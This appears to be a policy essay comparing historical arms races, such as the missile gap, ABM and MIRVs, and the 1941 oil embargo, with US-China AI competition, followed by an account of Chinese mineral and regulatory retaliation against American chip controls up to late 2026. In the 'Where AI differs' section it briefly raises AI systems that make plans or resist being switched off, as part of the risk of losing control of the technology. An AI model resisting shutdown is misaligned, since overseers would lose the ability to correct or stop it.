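Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned that Hitler might get an atomic bomb. The fear peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States was moving from research to building a weapon. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed its physicists were as good as his own. His warning also helped him argue for faster work on the American bomb.

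Germany decided against a crash programme in the same month that Compton wrote. Hitler's armaments chief and the physicists working on the problem expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Germany continued modest research, mainly on reactors.

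By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat the question as closed while any real possibility remained. Much better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of American scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies and seized German laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, they found what their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, as the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal* reports.

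Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the atomic bomb, once it was clear that Germany was not in the race. The project's purpose had already begun to change. In May 1943 the committee supervising it had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. By 1945 American leaders wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan, and some also wanted it to strengthen their position with Stalin. Historians still argue about how much concern about Stalin influenced the decision to use it.

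The United States overestimated Germany, which never responded to the American project because its leaders didn't think anyone could build a bomb in time. It then underestimated the Soviet Union, which responded through its spies and tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to call for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But they argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources that amounted to 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. No one knows how long the delay would have lasted, since physicists everywhere knew about fission. Historians also disagree about why Germany held back. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that the physicist Werner Heisenberg quietly discouraged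 the work. Mark Walker, who studied the German records, found that officials simply thought a bomb would take too long and cost too much. Most historians have found Walker more convincing.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans expected the Soviets to build large numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) before the United States could. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this expectation by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

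American intelligence agencies produced very different forecasts:

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| National estimate, August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 missiles in mid-1961, 700 in mid-1963 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 missiles in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 missiles in mid-1961, 200 in mid-1963 |
| National estimate, first half of 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
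| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The true number in 1961 was about four. The 1960 figures come from a declassified memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The forecasts closely matched each service's interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. A document in the State Department's published records shows that estimates for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125.

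Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the gap could say that the missiles were in the parts not photographed. The Corona satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, covered far more ground. The launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large and easy to spot, and the satellite photographs showed hardly any. The R-7 took as long as 20 hours to prepare for launch, and the Soviets had decided to build few of them and wait for a better missile.

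The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the national estimate of September 1961, says that new information had caused a "sharp downward revision". Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear weapons, who remembered the estimate as giving exactly four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The document gives 10 to 25 launchers, so even the corrected estimate was too high.

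Correcting the belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles did little to stop the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. The administration still expanded its missile programmes, and the country ended up with 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. According to Gresham, a popular military historian, the head of Strategic Air Command had pressed for about 10,000.

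Desmond Ball argued in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles largely because the Air Force and Congress wouldn't have accepted fewer. Other historians give more weight to military planning, since the Air Force wanted enough missiles to destroy Soviet bases as well as cities. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

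Khrushchev's bluff made his country less safe. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead, and Khrushchev could no longer claim superiority. The following year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion or to improve the nuclear balance cheaply. The Soviet Union then built the force that Americans had feared. By October 1972 American intelligence counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, about 50% more than the United States had.

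### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American analysts saw signs of a second, much larger system in the north-west of the country and feared it could protect Soviet cities from American retaliation. The second system turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

The United States responded with MIRVs, multiple warheads that let a single missile attack several targets and so overwhelm a defence. It had also been working on its own missile defence for years. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), by the Pentagon's research office, DDRE, puts American spending on this work at about $2.4 billion by the end of fiscal year 1961.

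In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that a build-up by either side would set off a reaction by the other, whatever the two intended, and that "this action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. He argued that if the United States built a full defence against Soviet missiles, Moscow would just build more missiles. But in the same speech he announced a smaller defence against China, which President Johnson wanted partly because the Republicans were ready to attack him for having no missile defence.

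Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to object to missile defences. When McNamara argued against them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site per country.

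The treaty did not limit multiple warheads (MIRVs). The United States first deployed them in 1970 and kept deploying them after the treaty had removed most of the Soviet defences they were meant to defeat. The Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. MIRVs made both countries' land-based missiles more vulnerable, because a single missile could destroy several in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser when MIRVs went into service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

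Critics of McNamara's theory say it overstates the influence of American actions. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, Trachtenberg (2020) relies on two strategists of the 1970s, Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that the United States had not instigated the race, and Colin Gray, who argued that each country's build-up had many causes of its own. Wohlstetter also accused American intelligence of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments after the missile gap. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, has his own reasons to prefer this view, but the Soviet numbers of 1972 are hard to explain as a response to American missiles alone, since the United States had stopped adding ICBMs in 1967.

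These doubts arose inside the government too. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified, whose sponsors worried that the action-reaction model had badly misled American arms policy. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) found several reasons for multiple warheads besides Soviet defences, including the Air Force's wish to hit more targets and engineers' interest in a promising technology.

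Explanations of why the Soviets signed the ABM Treaty also differ. Supporters of McNamara's theory say that American arguments gradually persuaded them that missile defences were dangerous. Nixon and Kissinger thought that the Soviets signed because Congress had funded an American defence, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. If Nixon and Kissinger were right, funding meant to put the United States ahead also made an agreement possible. Both explanations could be true, because the Soviets could have accepted that defences were dangerous and still wanted to stop a better-funded American one.

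### The oil embargo on Japan

The nearest historical parallel to the American chip controls is the oil embargo of 1941, when the United States cut off a supply that Japan needed and could not quickly replace. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in American banks, so that Japan needed official permission to pay for oil. American officials never released the money. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also imposed restrictions, which cut Japan off from the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

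Two days before the freeze, Roosevelt told visitors that if the United States had cut off the oil earlier, Japan would probably have invaded the East Indies, "and you would have had war". Dean Acheson, the State Department official who did most to stop the payments, thought that no rational Japanese leader would attack a country so much stronger than his own.

Japan's navy chief told the emperor at the end of July 1941 that the country had enough oil for two years, or for 18 months if it went to war. Japan used up more of it with every month of negotiation. In early September, Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war if diplomacy had not succeeded by early October. The United States wanted Japan to leave China, and Japan refused. On 7 December, Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japan seized the oil of the East Indies.

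Japan was already an aggressor before the embargo. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the United States froze Japanese assets, Japan's leaders had already decided to advance further south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Continued American sales would have supported this expansion. The embargo gave Japan a deadline and made immediate war look better than waiting.

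Historians disagree about who decided on a total embargo. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), argued that Roosevelt had wanted to let some oil through and that Acheson and other officials turned the freeze into a complete ban while the president was away. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought that Roosevelt knew about the ban and accepted it, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union during the German invasion. If Utley is right, officials can turn a limited measure into a severe one without anyone weighing the risk of war.

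### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspections. American officials believed that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so they thought a country that broke the ban would gain little.

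The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It created Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and over time the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

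The American government suspected the truth and accused Moscow of a violation in 1980, but couldn't prove it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible for years. Once he could investigate there in the 1990s, his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that it existed.

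This is the best historical example for people who think trusting a rival can be the worse mistake. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. But some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

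American deception may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) is the fullest history, could not establish how much this influenced Soviet decisions. There were certainly other motives. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted the programme to the Soviet leadership partly to get money for molecular biology, in which the country had fallen far behind, and this gave him an incentive to believe or claim that the Americans were ahead.

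### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with few American guards. Officials worried that a thief, a rogue officer or an ally might use one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, to stop anyone without the code from arming these weapons. An accident could also have set off a weapon. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards exploding.

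A Soviet weapon fired by mistake could have started a war just as an American one could, so American officials had reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. American officials and scientists also raised the subject with their Soviet counterparts.

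The Soviet Union later used its own locks, but it is uncertain how much the Americans influenced that decision. Soviet leaders already distrusted their generals enough to keep nuclear warheads under separate guard, and might have adopted locks anyway. The Americans risked very little because they had explained an idea without handing over codes or designs.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether rival states share safety methods depends on the type of technology as well as the politics. A government can pass on a simple method by describing the general idea. More complicated methods require engineers from both countries to work closely together, so they must trust each other and risk revealing more about their own weapons. The United States helped the Soviet Union during the Cold War but declined to share more advanced nuclear weapon locks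 with China in the 1990s, although relations with China were much less hostile.

A lock can also increase risk, because a government that is more confident in its control of its weapons may keep more of them ready to fire. And having a safety device doesn't ensure that people will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

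### What the cases have in common

The missile defence case is the best evidence for the spiral model. Both governments wanted protection, each thought the other's measures threatening, and both ended up with more warheads and more vulnerable missiles. The locks show that rivals can have a common interest in safety even in the year of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet biological programme supports the deterrence model, in which restraint can be risky, because the Soviets responded to American disarmament by building more. But if Alibek's beliefs, as he described them, were typical, the programme was also partly a spiral, because officials imagined an American programme and raced against it.

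Japan is harder to classify. The deterrence model should apply because Japan was an aggressor, but American firmness didn't stop it. One explanation is that the Americans hurt Japan badly before they had enough forces in the Pacific to make war look hopeless, and demanded more than Japan's leaders would give up. A government can therefore be right about a rival's motives and still choose a policy that leads to war.

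Neither model fits the German bomb or the missile gap very well, because the main error in both cases was about capabilities. Hitler was at least as aggressive as Compton feared, but his government wasn't building a bomb. Khrushchev was dangerous too, but had only four missiles. People can know that a rival is hostile without knowing what it is building, but Americans who argue for keeping a lead in AI often treat the two as the same.

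In several of the cases, a policy also lasted longer than the belief that had justified it. The Manhattan Project continued after Alsos, the missile build-up after the satellite photographs, and MIRVs after the ABM Treaty. By then, each programme had new purposes, and people's careers and budgets depended on it. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore have the most effect before a government has committed much money. Better information about Chinese safeguards may not change American policy by itself, because that policy already has years of laws, contracts and speeches behind it.

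Six well-known cases can't establish how often adversarial policies go wrong. Historians write more about disasters and near-disasters than about rivalries in which one side pulled ahead without incident. For example, the Western allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War without causing a war.

### Where AI differs

Governments built the weapons in these cases and could stop by ending the funding. AI companies have customers and private investors, so they would keep building better models even if the United States and China ended their rivalry.

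AI is also useful in almost every industry. The ABM Treaty cost neither country much economically, because interceptors had no commercial use. An agreement to limit AI could mean giving up better medicine or faster growth, and each government would have to weigh that loss against the danger. In this respect the most useful parallel is oil, which ran Japan's factories as well as its warships. But Japan had to keep replacing the oil it burned, while a Chinese company can keep using its existing chips for years. A chip embargo is therefore much less likely to create a deadline like the one Japan faced in 1941.

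The Corona satellites could find Soviet missiles because an R-7 launcher was enormous and easy to recognise. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and disagree about which country was ahead. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the photograph won't show whether the computers inside are training a model to design weapons or recommending videos. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better parallel than missiles, because an ordinary-looking laboratory could be making either vaccines or weapons, and outsiders learned about the weapons work mainly from a defector.

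A bluff should also be easier with AI than with missiles. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an AI advance and cause others to spend heavily trying to match something impossible. Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages lasted about four years before photographs disproved it. Anyone can test a public AI model, which gives some protection against bluffs, but a government could still make false claims about secret ones.

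Ideas in AI spread far faster than ideas in nuclear weapons did. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and it deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and anyone can copy an open-weight model immediately. A dangerous AI capability is therefore harder to contain once any country has it.

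The most important difference is that an AI system could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to attack. Nuclear weapons have had accidents, including one that nearly caused a disaster in North Carolina, but a bomb doesn't make plans or resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues describe the dangers of being overtaken and of provoking a war as familiar from earlier arms races, but they regard losing control of the technology as new. A government in an ordinary arms race can believe that a large enough lead would make it safe, but it couldn't rely on a lead to protect it from its own AI. A rival's AI accident could harm it too, which gives it a stronger reason to help the rival with safety than the United States had in 1962.

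### Careless talk of an arms race

Belfield and Ruhl call an aggressive Chinese Communist Party a real threat, and they don't claim that every race is imaginary. They warn against suboptimal arming, the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that doesn't suit the dangers a state faces. They want officials to gather intelligence on a rival's capabilities and intentions, and to listen to dissenters. During the missile gap, the government sidelined the Army and Navy's lower estimates, which were the closest to the truth.

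Part of their evidence about AI is now out of date. In July 2022 they dismissed some of the warnings about an "AI gap" with China as frothy, because the United States and its allies dominated chips, talent and important research. Chinese models have since come within months of the best American ones. But the historical argument doesn't depend on the size of the American lead. Compton reasoned in 1942 that an able rival must be doing whatever he would do in its place, and that reasoning is just as unreliable when the rival is close behind.

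The word "race" can mislead even where two states are clearly building up their forces. A War on the Rocks article objects to the common description of today's nuclear build-up as an arms race, noting that the United States won't be able to make even 80 plutonium cores a year until the 2030s, though it could make thousands a year during the Cold War. AI spending looks much more like a race on this measure, but most of the money comes from companies rather than governments.

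The word "race" also suggests a finish line. The Manhattan Project had one, the moment the first bomb worked. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The missile competition went on for decades without either side winning, and the American lead of 1961 was gone in about ten years. However, none of the six cases can rule out that self-improving AI would give the leader a lasting advantage.

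## How China has retaliated against American measures

Unlike Japan in 1941, China can withhold a great deal that the United States needs. Since 2023 it has responded to American measures mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American companies can't easily buy elsewhere. It has also investigated American chip companies and discouraged Chinese firms from buying their products. These steps have halted production at factories and won China some concessions. But China took several of them in response to tariffs, which complicates any claim that American AI policy provoked them.

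### From licences to a ban

On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in specialised chips, fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. The requirement took effect on 1 August and covered eight gallium items and six germanium items, according to Global Times (2023). China cited national security as the reason. Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) describes the move as apparently meant as a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had introduced since 2022. The Netherlands had published its own limits on chip-making machines three days earlier.

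The 2023 licences applied to every destination, but in December 2024 China singled out the United States. On 2 December the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips and chip-making equipment. The next day China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and announced stricter checks on graphite. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, shows that the ministry also barred American military users from buying any Chinese dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. This is the clearest case of China retaliating against chip policy, because President Trump's new tariffs did not begin until two months later.

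### Rare earths and the tariff war

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods soon after he returned to office, citing China's part in the fentanyl trade. On 4 February 2025, the day the first increase took effect, China began to require export licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. On 2 April Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China required licences for seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium. CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025) gives the official reasons as national security and non-proliferation.

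Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium let a magnet keep working at high temperatures, so car makers and weapons makers need them. China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining and makes about the same share of the strongest magnets.

China also targeted particular companies that April. It barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It put 11 more on its unreliable entity list. Companies on that list cannot trade with China or make new investments there.

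In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs for 90 days, but magnets remained scarce. American officials accused China of delaying export licences. China complained that the Commerce Department had undermined the agreement a day later by warning companies about Huawei's AI chips. Washington then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After more talks in London in June, China sped up its licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker AI chip it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets.

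### The affiliates rule and China's answer

The American government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. A listed company could often avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. To stop this, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the affiliates rule into effect on 29 September 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule automatically covered any foreign company in which listed organisations held at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Their stakes were added together, so two listed companies with 25% each would be enough.

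Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced a much wider set of controls covering lithium batteries, synthetic graphite, superhard materials and more rare earths. Its most ambitious part applied to goods made outside China. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need permission from Beijing to export certain magnets, parts containing them, and metals for coating chips if:

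- listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of the item's value;
- someone had produced the item with Chinese rare earths and Chinese technology for refining, magnet-making or recycling;
- the item itself came from China.

China's export rules covered some sales between foreign companies. If a Japanese company had sold a $100 motor part to a German one, ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in the part's magnets would alone have brought the sale under Chinese law. The rules also required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content and the permits required.

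China's commerce ministry aimed some of its export controls directly at AI. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include all leading AI chips, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. It would normally refuse foreign military users, companies on its control lists and those companies' subsidiaries. Chambers' *International Trade* (2026) calls the restriction on subsidiaries China's first 50% ownership rule. It clearly resembles the American rule, and the controls also resemble earlier American claims of authority over foreign chips made with American tools.

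Most of the controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they were still mainly a threat on 10 October, when Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

### A truce that keeps the weapons

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims that China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The Chinese notices fell far short of this and only suspended controls temporarily. On 7 November the commerce ministry suspended six announcements from October until 10 November 2026, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reported. Two days later it suspended the 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium,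 antimony and superhard materials to the United States until 27 November 2026.

The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as an exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions. Neither government repealed its rule, so either could reinstate its own without drafting a new one. China's licence requirements from 2023, February 2025 and April 2025 stayed in force, as did its ban on sales to American military users.

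Smaller disputes continued during the truce. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Chinese AI, robotics and electric-vehicle companies to a list of firms that it says help China's military. China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) reports that the ten companies include MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth. China also barred its government agencies from buying from 46 American companies. The article calls the response largely symbolic, though it targeted two companies that Washington was paying to reduce American dependence on China.

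The two governments extended the truce in September 2026, but only until 10 January 2027. According to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*, they announced the extension as Xi arrived in Washington, and China agreed to buy more soybeans. Einar Tangen, a Beijing-based analyst, called the extension "a temporary sandbag holding back a structural flood". In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and matching Chinese notices put the new date into effect.

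The truce soon faced a harder test when the United States announced restrictions on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the United States had "abused export controls". China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

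In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing had reasons to wait. Chinese officials, she says, attributed the new restrictions to divisions within the American government and wanted to preserve their relationship with Trump. She also thought that restoring the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

Both sides nevertheless kept adding measures. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 30 November China said that exporters of some advanced humanoid robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls this a response to America's July restrictions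 on foreign robots. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, so China could restrict supply in this field too.

### Pressure on American chip companies

China has also used its regulators and large market against American chip companies. In May 2023 its internet regulator, the CAC, said that products from the memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. This came seven months after the first American chip controls and six weeks before the gallium licences.

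Chinese regulators have also put pressure on Nvidia. On 9 December 2024, a week after the new American controls, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier takeover. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. In September the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the law. The same month, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

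China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips on 13 September 2025, the day after the United States added more Chinese companies to the Entity List. On 10 October it began investigating Qualcomm over its purchase of an Israeli chip designer. Fortune (2025) reports that, under the Busan deal, China agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain.

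China continued to put pressure on Nvidia's sales during the truce, including by restricting H200 imports, which makes the pressure hard to treat simply as retaliation. A government might discourage purchases of American chips to punish the United States, but also to help Huawei or guard against American surveillance. Beijing loses little by dropping an investigation, whereas allowing large chip imports would reduce demand for the domestic industry it wants to build.

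### Why licences are useful for retaliation

Retaliation of this kind works best when a country dominates a step in production that others can't quickly replace. The United States and its allies have such a position in advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China has one in refined minerals. China makes nearly all of the world's new gallium. Producers recover gallium as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so an American company can't solve a shortage by opening a gallium mine.

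China's dominance in rare earths loses value if China uses it too often, because rare earths exist in many places and customers who fear another shortage will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. But a new refinery takes years to build, and China's controls on refining technology can lengthen the delay. The American government has invested in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to build up supply outside China, which probably explains why China targeted them.

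A licence requirement also gives officials more choices than a ban. They can approve applications quickly, ask for more documents, grant smaller quantities or wait. They can favour a hospital supplier over a missile maker, or a German buyer over an American one, without publishing a new rule. If relations improve, they can issue general licences that cover many shipments. Affected companies often can't tell whether a delay is political or bureaucratic, and the government can deny that it is retaliating.

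Third countries suffer because minerals and chips pass through many of them. Under its December 2024 ban, China threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the banned goods to the United States. The October 2025 rules would have gone much further by covering trade between two foreign countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that American officials may similarly impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule on rented chips. A South Korean factory that uses American machines and Chinese materials could therefore need permission from both governments, each trying to keep the product from the other.

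### Effects on prices, shipments and factories

Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month in which exporters needed licences. Buyers had stocked up in July, and shipments resumed later in smaller amounts. The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. That is about 0.01% of a $29 trillion economy, though the loss could be large for the companies affected.

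The actual ban also failed to stop all shipments. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, far more than usual, and some of it had probably come from China. From the evidence up to this point, a supporter of chip controls could reasonably conclude that an American lead was worth enduring Chinese retaliation.

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 did much more damage. Within about a month, the European price of dysprosium had roughly tripled to $850 a kilogram, and terbium had risen from $965 to $3,000. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, about three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week that month because it lacked magnets. China imposed the licences in response to American tariffs, but they also disrupted production in Japan, where Suzuki stopped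 making its Swift car.

Magnet exports to the United States recovered quickly once Beijing wanted them to, rising from 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, after the London talks. But formally suspending restrictions doesn't guarantee normal supplies. In November 2026, a year into the truce, Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, but gave no figure.

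### Answers to AI policy and answers to tariffs

The dates make it possible to separate some of China's answers to AI policy from its answers to tariffs.

| Chinese measure | American measure before it | What China was probably answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Chip controls, from October 2022 | Chip policy |
| Mineral ban, 3 December 2024 | New chip controls, one day earlier | Chip policy |
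| Licences for tungsten and four other metals, 4 February 2025 | Tariffs that took effect the same day | Tariffs |
| Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs, two days earlier | Tariffs |
| Wider controls, 9 October 2025 | Affiliates rule, ten days earlier | Export controls and the trade talks |
| Controls on ten companies, June 2026 | Additions to the Pentagon's list | Military and technology policy |
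| Robot licences, 30 November 2026 | Limits on foreign robots, in July | Technology policy |

China's most damaging retaliation, the rare-earth export licensing requirements of April 2025, was a response to American tariffs. China would probably have imposed them even if the United States had dropped every chip control but kept the tariffs. Its clearest responses to American AI policy did comparatively little harm.

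China's retaliation in October 2025 is the hardest to attribute to American AI policy. The affiliates rule would have blocked one route by which Chinese companies obtained AI chips, but it also covered subsidiaries of listed companies in other industries. The two governments were negotiating over trade at the time, and China may have wanted leverage at the Busan meeting. The settlement then dealt with fentanyl, tariffs, farm goods, minerals and chip companies together.

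Such deals let a government use retaliation in one dispute to win concessions in another. China restricted rare earths because of tariffs, and by July 2025 it had regained access to American chip-design software and the H20 chip. An American official planning new chip controls therefore has to consider wider relations with China, even if the controls have nothing to do with trade.

### Did American controls provoke the retaliation?

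Critics of the controls can argue that the escalation failed, because the United States tightened its rules, China retaliated with more painful measures, and the United States backed down. Their best example is the affiliates rule, which the US government suspended after about six weeks. The government had usually presented export controls as a national security issue, separate from trade, but it gave up this one in a trade deal.

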